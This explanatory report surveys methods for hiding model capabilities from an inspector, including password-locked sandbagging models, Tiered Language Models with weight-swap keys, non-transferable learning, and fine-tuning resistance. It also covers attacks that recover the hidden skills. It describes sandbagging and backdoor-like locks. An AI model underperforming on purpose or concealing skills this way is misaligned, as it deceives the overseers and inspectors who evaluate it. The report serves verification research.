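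Later work has mostly confirmed the 2024 results for simple locks. Le and colleagues locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy they could close. If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, raising its score to 82% closes 90% of the gap. Fine-tuning closed 90% to 103% of the gap and was no less effective on the largest model. Editing the models' internal signals closed 94% to 101%.

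These tests were easy, however. The main task was multiple-choice school science. Le and colleagues trained each lock on no more than 240 questions, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues used about 5,000 problems for mathematics. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that a lightly trained password lock didn't work at all, and the model behaved like an average of its locked and unlocked versions.

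*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used a model with 70 billion weights, also had some success recovering skills through training. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. That is a good reason for caution when a password-locked model stands in for a scheming AI. It matters less for arms control, where the owner would build the lock, but the owner could choose a better lock.

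Le and colleagues also tested a stronger lock, which Hofstätter and colleagues introduced in 2025. It adds a second stage of training, called circuit-breaking, which teaches the model to keep its internal signals almost unchanged when the password is present and to make them unlike the originals across a range of layers when it is missing. With the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original model's. Without it, fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap, and editing the signals made accuracy slightly worse.

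This is the most important change since 2024, because it suggests that a developer can keep a hidden skill almost intact and still make it hard to recover by fine-tuning. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Hofstätter and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning for bringing out hidden capabilities. An inspector with more data and computing power might do better, but it would be a mistake to rely on that. An inspector who fine-tunes a model and sees little improvement can no longer conclude that it has few hidden capabilities.

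The stronger lock may still have the old weakness that the password doesn't have to be exactly right. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built plain and circuit-broken locks in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They saved the internal traces that the password left in the model's attention (the part that uses information from earlier text) and replayed them when the password was absent. This restored full performance on both kinds of lock. The correct password was "|DEPLOYMENT-7731|", but traces of "|DEPLOYMENT-0000|" and even "|GALVANIZE-9137|" worked about as well.

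Tan and colleagues also prove that replaying a string's traces gives the same answers as putting the string in the prompt. An inspector without access to the weights should therefore be able to open these locks by typing something similar to the password, but they would have to guess what kind of string to try. Tan and colleagues trained their locks without any wrong passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues did include wrong passwords, so their locks are probably harder to open this way. Tiered Language Models avoid the problem because their key never appears in the prompt.

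## Can one set of weights hold a weak public model and a stronger keyed one?

One set of weights can hold both, at least in small models. In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues published Tiered Language Models, which gain a further ability when someone with the key swaps some of their parts around. This is the published design closest to what a deceptive state would need.

Developers who release a model's weights to everyone can't easily restrict its riskier abilities. The key would serve a legitimate purpose by letting them reserve those abilities for trusted users. But storing two networks in one set of weights is an older idea, and researchers tried it in 2020 as a way to smuggle a network.

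### Hiding one image classifier inside another

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes a hypothetical industrial spy who wants to get a company's secret model out of the building. The spy trains a harmless model for public release and hides the secret one in the same weights. An accomplice uses a key to rearrange the weights and recover the secret model. The paper calls the hidden network a TrojanNet.

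The spy has to find weights that work in two different orders. Let h be the network with its weights in the stored order, and h′ the same network after the key has shuffled the weights in each layer. At every step of training, the spy measures the error of h on some public examples and the error of h′ on some secret ones, then adjusts the weights to reduce the total:

L = L_public(h) + L_secret(h′)

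Every weight ends up doing two jobs in two places. This works because large networks have more weights than their tasks require.

In one test, a single image classifier with about 25 million weights learned to recognize ten categories of picture with its weights in one order, and 100 categories with the same weights shuffled into another order. It scored 94.33% on the first task and 75.15% on the second. Two separate classifiers, each trained on one task, scored 94.45% and 75.14%. The key can be a short password, which a computer expands into the full shuffle.

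Guo and colleagues assumed that the inspector knows the method, the secret task and everything else except the key. They proved that deciding whether any reordering of a network does well enough on a given task is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed reordering, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They conclude that detection is "computationally infeasible", which goes too far because the proof is about the hardest cases, and the networks people train may be much easier.

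An inspector might also find signs of a hidden network without finding the key. In the main experiments, each network stored a separate set of normalisation values (numbers that keep its internal signals in a suitable range) for each key, so an extra set would have revealed the hidden network. Guo and colleagues also trained networks without these values, but they were slightly less accurate.

They also took a network trained on the 100-category task, with nothing hidden in it, and rearranged its weights to match those of a network trained on the ten-category task as closely as they could. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on the ten categories, not far below the 93.35% of a network trained on them. An inspector who finds an order of the weights that performs a forbidden task therefore hasn't proved that anyone hid it there. Millions of weights seem to be enough to assemble a passable copy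 of another network of the same size.

The length of the key helps show whether a hidden skill is stored in the weights or in the key. A key that rearranges millions of weights takes a lot of information to write down, so much of the skill may be in the rearrangement itself. A short password can't contain an image classifier, so if a password is enough to make the network perform a second task, the network must already have had that ability.

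Researchers later found other ways to hide networks. *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) describes keeping the secret network in selected filters of a model and retraining the other filters until the whole model does an ordinary task. The key identifies the selected filters. With the method in *Towards Deep Network Steganography* (2023), the key holder recovers the secret network without any loss.

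### Swapping parts between layers

TrojanNet's public and secret networks share no learned features, so the secret one can't use what the public one has learned. In a Tiered Language Model, the key moves only about 5% of the weights and leaves the rest in place, so the keyed arrangement can build on the public model's general knowledge. That makes the design more relevant to a restricted skill such as breaking into computer networks, which depends on broad knowledge of computing.

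The key is a list of pairs of model components to swap, rather than individual weights. Each component is either an attention head, which brings in information from earlier in the text, or a unit of the MLP, the block in each layer that further processes each token. The two components in a pair always come from different layers. Swapping them within a layer would have no effect, because the layer adds up their contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter.

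The order of the layers matters. Suppose one step doubles a number and the next adds 3. Starting from 5, the result is 13. The same two steps in reverse order give 16.

In a timing test on a model with 180 million weights, swapping the two pairs of attention heads and 878 pairs of MLP units specified by the key took about a millisecond. Repeating the swaps restores the model's public arrangement exactly.

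### Two stages of training

The first stage is pretraining, which starts from scratch and uses ordinary web text. Let S be the weights in the parts that the key moves. The model processes the text in both arrangements. The weights in S then change only to reduce the errors of the keyed arrangement, while all the other weights change to reduce the errors of both:

S: reduce L_keyed

all other weights: reduce ½ L_public + ½ L_keyed

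The public arrangement still contains the weights in S, but in positions they weren't trained for, so the rest of the model has to learn to work around them. At the end of this stage, both arrangements write English about equally well, and the key doesn't yet unlock any extra capability.

The second stage adds the private ability. El Feghali and colleagues freeze all the weights outside S and train S on private data, with the model in its keyed arrangement. Changing S could also change the public model, so they add a penalty for that. Apart from a minor stabilising term, training minimises

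L = L_private(keyed) + 0.1 × D

where D measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have moved from those it made before this stage.

The method also works with more than one key. El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with three keys, each for a different 5% of the weights. The first key unlocked German, adding the second also unlocked Turkish, and adding the third also unlocked Spanish. The public model barely changed. An inspector who obtains one key therefore can't assume it is the only one.

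### Starting from a finished model

The first stage appears to be essential. El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped parts within Qwen-3-8B, a finished model with 8 billion weights. Swapping 5% of the model reduced its score on the MMLU exam from 74.7% to 50.8%. They also took an ordinary model with 180 million weights, applied a key, and trained the moved parts on 2 billion tokens of Spanish. In the keyed arrangement, the model's English was very poor at first and never caught up with that of a model that had gone through both stages.

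If this holds for large models, a state would have to plan the lock before pretraining, because it couldn't add one to a model it already had. But after applying the key to the ordinary model, the researchers trained only the 5% of weights that the key moved. Training the whole model for much longer in both arrangements might still succeed.

An owner could also use the Qwen swaps as a lock, although El Feghali and colleagues treat the swapped model as a damaged version of a good one. The owner could give the inspector the swapped model, which scores 50.8%, and keep the list of swaps needed to restore the original, which scores 74.7%. This lock would be much cruder than a tiered model. It would make the model worse at everything instead of hiding one skill, and an inspector could probably repair some of the damage by fine-tuning. But it would need no special pretraining.

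### What the key unlocked

The main experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million weights. At both sizes, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public one barely changed. At the smaller size, the keyed arrangement predicted Spanish text about as well as an ordinary model given the same Spanish training.

The keyed model's output is good only relative to the public model's. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the larger model with its key continued "una de las ciudades de la provincia de Madrid" (one of the cities in the province of Madrid), which is fluent but doesn't name the capital. The public arrangement repeated fragments of the prompt.

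For the second test, El Feghali and colleagues trained the larger model's keyed arrangement on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. On AlpacaEval, which automatically judges how well models follow instructions, the keyed arrangement had a win rate above 85%, compared with about 15% for the public one. When asked to describe the winning play in a championship game, the public arrangement repeated "The pass is a touchdown pass", while the keyed one wrote a coherent account.

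The third test, on the smaller model, used the 400 invented biographies, which only the keyed arrangement could recall.

These are real differences, but none of the tests involved programming, long chains of reasoning or tasks with many steps. The key also adds an ability that the public model never had, so the public model has to contain no knowledge of the subject beforehand. That is easy to arrange when the subject is invented people, but it would be harder for network intrusion, because a model that is good at programming already contains much of the knowledge an intruder needs.

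The keyed arrangement need not add much computation to training. Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation, but if the keyed one takes part only once every f steps, the extra falls to about 100/f per cent, or 5% when f is 20. In tests with the smaller model, training the keyed arrangement less often hardly affected how well it learned Spanish afterwards. The public arrangement in that model also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model. The main experiments trained both arrangements at every step. Even doubling the computation might not deter a government that badly wanted to hide something.

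The key is also small. El Feghali and colleagues estimated its size by counting how many keys are possible. If N parts could move and the key makes k swaps, the number is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!)

With four parts and one swap, this gives 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6 possible keys, one for each pair of parts. Identifying one of six keys takes less than 3 bits. The same calculation, done separately for attention heads and MLP units, gives the paper's key size of 266 kibibytes for a model with 100 billion weights. This is the size under ideal compression, and the actual key files are larger.

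A key that size is far too small to contain a complex skill. The design differs in this way from locks such as AdaLoc, where the key consists of missing weights. The owner of a tiered model gives the inspector everything needed for the hidden skill except the instructions for arranging it.

### Fine-tuning without the key

El Feghali and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could bypass the lock. Their model had memorised the ages, professions, hobbies and salaries of 400 invented people. They gave an attacker this model and the biographies of 200 of those people. The attacker fine-tuned the whole model on those biographies without using the key, then asked it about the other 200 people.

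The tiered model learned the 200 biographies within a few passes through the data but got none of the others right, even after 100 passes. A model that had not seen any of the biographies before this training did the same. By contrast, training on a few good answers often breaks a simple password lock. The tiered model doesn't seem to have a general withholding behavior that training could undo.

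But invented facts are an unusual thing to hide. No one can work out one fictional person's salary from another's, so the attacker could succeed only by recovering the stored facts. Skills differ because training on some examples helps with others. An inspector who fine-tuned a locked model on intrusion tasks might get good results by teaching it to break into networks rather than by unlocking an ability it already had.

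As with password locks, it is more useful to test whether the locked model learns the skill faster than an ordinary one would. If it doesn't, the inspector could fine-tune the model extensively and still not know how good the owner's keyed version is. El Feghali and colleagues could have tested this with Spanish, but they ran the fine-tuning attack only on the biographies.

Instruction following would be a particularly poor choice of ability to hide this way. An inspector would recognise the public model's rambling as normal for a model without instruction training, and could train it on Alpaca or a similar dataset.

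### Guessing the key

Even the model with 180 million weights has about 2^48,000 possible keys, so no one could try them all. El Feghali and colleagues therefore tested what an attacker could do with part of the key. They applied random selections of 5% to 100% of the correct swaps and averaged the results of 100 selections at each level. The model recalled almost none of the biographies until they applied more than 90% of the swaps, and it did hardly better with 85% than with 5%.

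By this measure, an attacker couldn't improve a guess step by step, but other signals might change more gradually. For example, an inspector could score each guess by how well the model predicts ordinary English text, without knowing which skill the key unlocks. This might work because the keyed arrangement learned English during pretraining, while random swaps tend to damage a model. The attack that recovered a complete HPNN key worked in a similar way, though with help from an unlocked copy.

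It is unclear whether this would work on a tiered model, because the model's English might get worse after the first few correct swaps and recover only near the end. El Feghali and colleagues say that an attacker with a lot of computing power might search for the key in a structured way or study the model's internal signals. They tested neither approach and have no cryptographic proof that rules out such attacks.

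A huge number of possible keys isn't enough to protect a secret. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others. Trained weights have patterns too, and attackers have used those patterns to recover secret orderings in related systems.

One of these systems, ArrowCloak, protects a company's model on its customers' devices. It disguises the weights, partly by reordering them, and keeps the secrets needed to undo the disguise in a protected area of the processor. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that works when the company has fine-tuned its model from a public one. The attacker needs no training data and never queries the model. They remove the other parts of the disguise, then undo the reordering by matching each piece of the weights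 to the most similar piece of the public model. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights would be computationally hard.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that protects language models. Because the system reuses a fixed set of random vectors to mask its calculations, an attacker can recover the secret orderings layer by layer, starting from the model's input, until all the weights are exposed.

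Neither attack applies directly to tiered models. A tiered model is trained from scratch, so there may be no public original to compare it with, and the public model runs without the key. Still, both attacks are good reasons not to trust a secret ordering just because no one has broken it yet.

The researchers have published one of their models, McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, with its key, so anyone can practise an attack and check the answer. It belongs to a series of models with about 20 million to 650 million weights. El Feghali and colleagues warn that in larger models the two arrangements may interfere with each other differently, or information may leak in new ways.

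### The trace in the weights

The second stage of training changes only the parts that the key moves, which can leave a trace in the weights. In the models that had learned Spanish or the biographies, many of the MLP units in the key had smaller weights than the other units. El Feghali and colleagues found almost no difference between randomly chosen groups of units.

They then tried to identify the key's parts by picking the smallest parts in each layer. In the biography model, this gave an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of the key that is found. They picked as many parts as the key contained, so both shares were also about 54%. Random picks would have been right roughly 5% of the time. In the model with three keys, the best overall F1 score was about 41%.

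In this test, the attacker already knew how many parts were in the key and how the design grouped the weights. An inspector wouldn't know either, or even whether there was a key. El Feghali and colleagues also looked for the trace only in models they had locked themselves. Every model has some units smaller than the rest, so an inspector would first need to know what sizes are normal in an unlocked model.

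A copy of the model from before the second stage would make the search much easier. All the weights outside S stay frozen during that stage, so an inspector could find the key's parts by checking which weights had changed.

An inspector who found the parts that the key swaps would still have to work out which part swaps with which to recover the key. For the key with 878 pairs of MLP units, there are more than 2^8,000 possible pairings. But an inspector who only wants to know whether a model has a lock may not need the right pairing.

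## How does non-transferable learning confine a model's skill to chosen data?

Non-transferable learning (NTL) makes a model's ability depend on the input. The weights stay the same, unlike those of a tiered model, which gains an ability when someone rearranges them. For example, a classifier might read handwritten digits on varied backgrounds (its source domain) but fail on the same digits in plain black and white (its target domain).

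Researchers usually want a model's skills to carry over to new kinds of data. A model that can read one style of digit, for example, is more useful if it can also read others. There is a branch of machine learning for this, and non-transferable learning (NTL) uses much of the same mathematics to prevent skills from carrying over.

### Rewarding wrong answers

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Wang and colleagues, who introduced NTL, lower the loss on the source domain while raising it on the target domain. In its simplest form, the quantity they minimise is

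L = L_source − 0.1 × L_target

Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.15 on the source and 0.5 on the target. Its score is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. A model with losses of 0.2 and 3.0 scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Lower scores are better, so training pushes toward the model that fails on the target, even though it is slightly worse on the source. If loss is measured by cross-entropy, as is common, a loss of 3.0 means that the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 5%.

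This formula can favour a useless model, because the target loss has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the probability of the right answer shrinks towards zero. A model with a source loss of 5 and a target loss of 100 would score 5 − 10 = −5, the best score so far, though it would be useless on both kinds of data. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the subtracted part at 1. The useless model then scores 5 − 1 = 4, so training no longer favours it.

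Another solution is to train the model towards a particular wrong answer, called a proxy target. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that training that only raises the loss may never converge, and that proxy targets make convergence easier. A method called DSO moves every label along by one, so the model learns to call a 3 a 4. The loss on these false labels can't go below zero, so it needs no cap. SOPHON, whose main purpose is to resist retraining, can train a classifier to give every possible answer the same probability.

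### Separating the features

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final part of one or two layers, which turns the features into an answer. Wang and colleagues worried that rewarding wrong answers might change only the final part. The features of a target picture would then still resemble those of a source picture showing the same digit, so someone with a few labelled target pictures could easily retrain the final part to classify target pictures correctly.

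They therefore also push the features of the two domains apart. To measure the distance, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two lists of features, z and z′, the similarity is e^(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The distance between the domains is then

MMD = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between them

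If every picture from both domains has the same features, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If each domain's features form a tight cluster far from the other's, it gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

The full objective multiplies the target loss by this distance:

L = L_source − min(1, 0.1 × L_target × D)

where D is the MMD after scaling and a cap of its own. Because of the multiplication, wrong answers earn the model nothing if the features of the two domains are identical. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, driving the MMD to its maximum makes the features carry more information about which domain a picture came from. Training for general use tries to get rid of that information.

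Later methods change which data the model learns to fail on, or how it fails. CUTI-domain redraws target pictures in the style of the source and trains the model to fail on both versions. H-NTL separates a picture's content from its style, then trains the model to classify target pictures by style, which is a poor guide to what they show. Non-transferable pruning brings the average features of the target's categories closer together and spreads out the features within each category, which makes the categories hard to tell apart.

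### Known and unknown target data

Wang and colleagues call the method target-specified NTL when the owner has examples of the data to exclude. In one test, they trained classifiers on handwritten digits with varied backgrounds. An ordinary classifier scored 91.3% on these digits and 97.0% on plain ones, which are easier. An NTL classifier with the plain digits as its target scored 89.2% on the digits with varied backgrounds and 11.7% on the plain ones, barely better than guessing. Across all their digit collections, target-specified NTL removed about 80% of the accuracy on the target and 1% to 2.3% of the accuracy on the source.

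Source-only NTL is for owners who want a model to work only on the source data but have no examples of the data they want to exclude. Wang and colleagues train an image generator to produce pictures that look less and less like the source, at five distances and in four directions, but still show recognisable digits. They then train the classifier to fail on these pictures. A classifier trained this way on digits with varied backgrounds scored 14.7% on plain digits, even though it had never seen any.

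Source-only NTL is less reliable than target-specified NTL because it depends on what the generator produces. An ordinary classifier trained on computer-made digits scored 60.4% on plain handwritten ones. Source-only NTL reduced this to 39.2%, while target-specified NTL reduced it to 10.7%.

The target-specified method would better suit a state that wanted to hide a skill, because the state would know which skill to target. The alternative would make a general-purpose model fail on everything unfamiliar, which would look strange to an inspector.

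### Adding a key for the excluded data

Wang and colleagues use a pixel pattern to mark an input as permitted, but they offer no key that restores a model's performance on a target domain once it has learned to fail there. Zeng and Lu (2022) provide one in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*. They imagine a service where regular users and members share one model, but only members get the key that makes it work on the excluded data. This arrangement is the most direct precedent for a state that gives an inspector a model and withholds the key.

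One test of non-transferable learning used BERT, a small language model. The model had to read two sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences came from five kinds of writing, including government documents, travel guides and fiction. An ordinary model trained on one kind scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others. After non-transferable training, the model scored between 32.6% and 40.0% on the excluded kind, where guessing would give 33.3%. Accuracy on the permitted kind fell by only about one percentage point on average.

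Zeng and Lu did this without labels for the excluded text, so the training never specified which answers to get wrong. They trained the model to answer correctly on the permitted text and to keep the features of the two kinds of text apart, using the MMD and an extra classifier trained to identify each example's kind. The part of the model that produces answers learned to use only the permitted text's features and failed on the excluded text.

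Zeng and Lu's theoretical support for this is fairly weak. It relies on a known result that the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half a measure of the distance between the domains, plus a constant. Pushing the domains apart raises this limit, which allows a larger error but doesn't guarantee one. They therefore present the effect as a hypothesis, which the experiments confirmed.

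Two kinds of key raised the model's average accuracy on the excluded text. The first was an ungrammatical sentence placed before the text, "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." It raised accuracy from 36.0% to 69.7%, about seven points short of an ordinary model. The second was an adapter with 99,000 weights, less than a thousandth of BERT's 109 million. It raised accuracy from 36.1% to 74.4%, roughly the same as an ordinary model.

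The adapter changes the numbers that represent a piece of excluded text so that they resemble those of permitted text. The rest of the model then processes the text normally, so most of the skill is in the file that everyone has.

The keys also depend on feature separation. When Zeng and Lu left out the MMD term, the sentence key did not help, and the model scored 41.6% without the key and 40.8% with it.

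This lock would be a crude way to deceive an inspector. Zeng and Lu report that the model tends to give the same answer to every excluded input. They add that the model could appear highly accurate if that answer were correct for most of the test, so an inspector would need questions with a good mix of correct answers. Their ethics statement warns that a malicious provider could use the method to plant an invisible backdoor. According to the survey, they did not test whether fine-tuning could break the lock.

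### Repairing the model with permitted data

Wang and colleagues tested their models against six methods for removing watermarks, and none restored the classifiers' accuracy on pictures carrying the excluded pattern. In the 2024 paper *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, however, Hong, Shen and Liu broke these locks without using any of the excluded data.

The researchers had noticed that the locked models failed on more data than intended. In one case, the permitted data were plain digits and the excluded data were digits on varied backgrounds. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the plain digits, an ordinary classifier still scored 95.6%, but the NTL model scored 66.1% and the CUTI-domain model scored 9.1%.

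An ordinary classifier becomes less confident as a picture gets noisier, but the locked models became more confident and tended to give noisy pictures the same single answer they gave to excluded ones. An attacker who has no excluded pictures can therefore use damaged copies of permitted ones instead.

The attack, TransNTL, starts with the model's weights and 10% of the source data. The attacker adds noise or blur to each picture and fine-tunes the model to treat the damaged copy as it treats the clean one. If f(x) is the model's answer to a clean picture x, and p(x) is a damaged copy, training minimises

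L = error on clean pictures + λ × difference between f(p(x)) and f(x)

where λ sets the weight of the second part. At each step, the attacker uses whichever type of damage currently causes the largest difference. The attack also favours solutions that hold up when the weights change slightly, because these tend to carry over better to new data.

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are two collections of small pictures, each sorted into ten categories. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 did not change the STL-10 accuracy of models trained to classify only CIFAR-10. The TransNTL attack raised that accuracy from 10.1% to 49.7% for a model trained with NTL, and from 9.9% to 62.3% for one trained with CUTI-domain. An ordinary model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 68.5% on STL-10.

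The biggest gain was about 72 points, from 17.6% to 89.3%, on pictures that differed from the permitted ones only by a faint pattern. Gains were smaller on VisDA, a harder pair of collections, where CUTI-domain rose from 10.3% to 31.2%, close to an ordinary model's 34.0%.

Hong and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the locked model in advance to handle damaged source pictures properly. Against this defence, TransNTL recovered no accuracy on STL-10 but still raised accuracy on VisDA from 7.0% to 23.6%.

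### Fifteen attacks on five locks

The 2025 survey came with NTLBench, a set of standard tests for NTL methods. Hong and colleagues used it to run fifteen attacks on five methods. Each attack used permitted data, labelled excluded data or unlabelled excluded data, in an amount equal to 10% of the training set.

The table gives the percentage of excluded pictures that each model classified correctly before the attacks, and the highest score that each type of attack achieved. An ordinary model scored 65.7%. CUPI-domain is a method closely related to CUTI-domain.

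| Method | Locked | Permitted data | Labelled excluded data | Unlabelled excluded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |

No method withstood all the attacks, and the best attack on each restored most of the missing accuracy. Every figure in the permitted-data column comes from TransNTL. The four simpler ways of fine-tuning on permitted data had almost no effect on most of the models.

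Labelled examples of the excluded data were the least useful kind of data against NTL and CUTI-domain. The best attempt with them raised CUTI-domain's accuracy on the excluded data to only 15.9% and cut its accuracy on permitted pictures from 85.1% to 13.3%. A different method, which used no labels, brought the same model to 63.8% on the excluded data. An inspector who tried only the obvious approach, fine-tuning on the suspected skill, might therefore wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

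As with password locks and tiered models, some of the improvement after training on labelled excluded data may be new learning.

All the attacks used the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 pair, and the classifiers were small. The survey also tested the locks on eight other groups of datasets before any attack, and found that they did much more damage on the more complex ones. On DomainNet, an ordinary model scored 45.6% on the permitted data. NTL reduced this to 7.6%, and CUPI-domain to 0.8%. H-NTL did best, at 33.3%. These results are a bad sign for using the methods on a general-purpose model, which has to remain good at almost everything else.

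### Disguising the input

The TransNTL attack requires the model's weights. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who sees only the model's output scores can also get around the lock. Its attack, JailNTL, changes the input pictures and leaves the model as it is.

The attacker needs 1% of the permitted data and some unlabelled excluded pictures. They train a disguising network to make the excluded pictures look like permitted ones, while a second network is trained to tell the two apart. A third network is trained to turn each disguised picture back into the original. This discourages the disguising network from erasing what the picture shows, since the third network couldn't recover the original cat from a blur.

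JailNTL then refines the disguise using the locked model's output scores. The model is unusually confident about excluded pictures and puts nearly all of them in one category, so the attacker adjusts the disguise until the confidence and the mix of answers look normal. The attacker can't calculate these adjustments directly without the weights, so they make small changes to the pictures and see how the scores change.

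When CIFAR-10 was permitted and STL-10 excluded, JailNTL raised accuracy on the excluded pictures from 9.8% to 61.4% for NTL and from 9.0% to 64.7% for CUTI-domain. Xiang and colleagues gave TransNTL the same 1% of the data, and it reached 27.2% and 60.3%, even though it also had access to the models' weights. JailNTL beat TransNTL in four of their six comparisons. Its results were weaker when STL-10 was permitted and CIFAR-10 excluded (39.8% and 43.5%) and on VisDA (21.7% and 25.4%).

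The attack didn't need the output scores. A simpler version that trained the disguise without using the locked model still reached 59.6% and 64.0% on STL-10, so the attack would probably work nearly as well on that dataset for someone who saw only the model's final answers.

The disguising network does much the same job as Zeng and Lu's adapter key, so Xiang and colleagues in effect made a key for image models that had never had one. If a lock works by telling permitted inputs from blocked ones, anyone who can make blocked inputs look permitted may be able to open it.

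### From pictures to general language models

In these image experiments, the source and target contain the same categories, so the excluded skill is one the model openly has, applied to pictures that look different. Recovering the skill means teaching the model to ignore the difference in appearance, which is why damaged copies of permitted pictures are enough for TransNTL. In Zeng and Lu's work, the model likewise does one task on several kinds of writing.

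An inspector shouldn't expect TransNTL's success on pictures to carry over to dangerous skills hidden in a general language model, because a skill such as breaking into a network takes knowledge that ordinary programming doesn't.

The owner would also have trouble defining the target domain. A request to find a flaw in a web server can read the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. The two kinds of request don't differ in style the way plain and coloured backgrounds do, and methods such as H-NTL depend on separating style from content. If the lock covered all such requests, the model would look strangely bad at ordinary security work. If it covered only openly hostile ones, an inspector could get around the lock by rewording the request, a simple version of JailNTL.

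Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about extending NTL. Their survey argues that defences against harmful fine-tuning of language models pursue a variant of the same objective, and that all existing NTL methods could serve this purpose with harmful data as the target. But the survey lists only one method for text, Zeng and Lu's, which classifies text rather than generating it. *Patronus* (2025) says the related methods that resist fine-tuning focus on simple classification and don't readily extend to image generators, which have many components and extensive knowledge from earlier training. General language models also have extensive prior knowledge.

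Researchers have had more success confining language models to chosen subjects by training them to refuse everything else. Yunis, Huo and colleagues did this with three families of models in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). When the training data included a wide variety of irrelevant requests, ordinary fine-tuning worked best. When there was less variety, circuit-breaking, the technique behind the stronger password locks, did quite well. Source-only NTL has a similar difficulty, because the owner needs examples that represent everything outside the permitted domain.

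Unlike Zeng and Lu's adapter, which unlocks a model, the adapters in *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) switch off individual skills such as mathematics or coding, so that a chatbot company can charge extra for them. The paper reports that the models refused every request for a locked skill and lost less than 7% of their usefulness elsewhere, and that fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. It studies a service whose customers have no access to the model's weights, so the results are weak evidence of how the locks would hold up against an inspector who does.

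These systems and the medical lock by Liu and colleagues show that training can separate subjects well enough to control access to them. But an inspector wouldn't mistake an open refusal for a lack of skill. Maximising the loss on the excluded subject, as the original NTL method does, would probably make a language model write nonsense about it, which would look odd. A plausible training target would be the answers of a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues used such answers in their password-locked models, so those models are arguably the closest equivalent of NTL for general language models.

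A model's skills may also be hard to separate. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that a skill doesn't necessarily belong to a particular set of components, so removing components can't cleanly delete one skill and keep another. *SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts the neurons that a language model uses for a restricted task and gives authorised users a key. It has to handle neurons that several tasks share, and its guarantee covers only neurons the owner has correctly linked to the task.

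An owner could avoid some of this by planning the separation before training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves a set of weights for a chosen subject, such as biology, and steers what the model learns about that subject into them. The owner can then erase those weights to remove the knowledge. The labelling doesn't have to be perfect, because unlabelled biology texts still mostly change the reserved weights.

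The method is meant to make models safer by permanently removing knowledge. But an owner could keep a copy of the erased weights and use it as a key to restore that knowledge later. If training had kept nearly all the model's knowledge of biology in those weights, an inspector could recover very little of it from the submitted model.

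## Can training make a model resist the fine-tuning an inspector relies on?

An owner can change a model so that anyone who fine-tunes it gets poor results or has to spend a lot of money. The model still shows everything it could do before, so this change hides nothing by itself. But fine-tuning is the inspector's best tool for bringing out hidden skills. Training on a single good answer was enough to unlock models with simple password locks, and training on the right data restored most of what non-transferable learning had removed. If an owner also made a locked model resistant to fine-tuning, an inspector who trained it on intrusion tasks and saw no improvement wouldn't know whether the model lacked the skill or the training had failed.

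Researchers have made models resist fine-tuning in small experiments, but a well-informed attacker can defeat most of their methods. The most durable method so far, Apple's DLR-Lock, made ordinary fine-tuning of a small language model take at least six times as much computation. None of these experiments used a model that also had a hidden skill, so they don't show how well a model could both hide a skill and resist fine-tuning.

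### Rehearsing the attack

SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues published in 2024, builds simulated attacks into training. The owner starts with a finished model and chooses a subject that nobody should be able to teach it. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy on that subject for 50 steps, as an attacker would, and measure the copy's error along the way. They then adjust the original model in the direction that makes those errors larger. After that they train it briefly on its normal task, so that it keeps its ordinary skill, and start again with a new copy. Overall, the owner is trying to minimise

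L = μ × (error on the normal task) − (error on the restricted subject after fine-tuning)

where μ sets how much the normal task counts.

Deng and colleagues ran this cycle 800 times. For each simulated attack, they picked the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at random from five values between 0.000001 and 0.01. They did this so that the protection would not depend on guessing the attacker's settings correctly.

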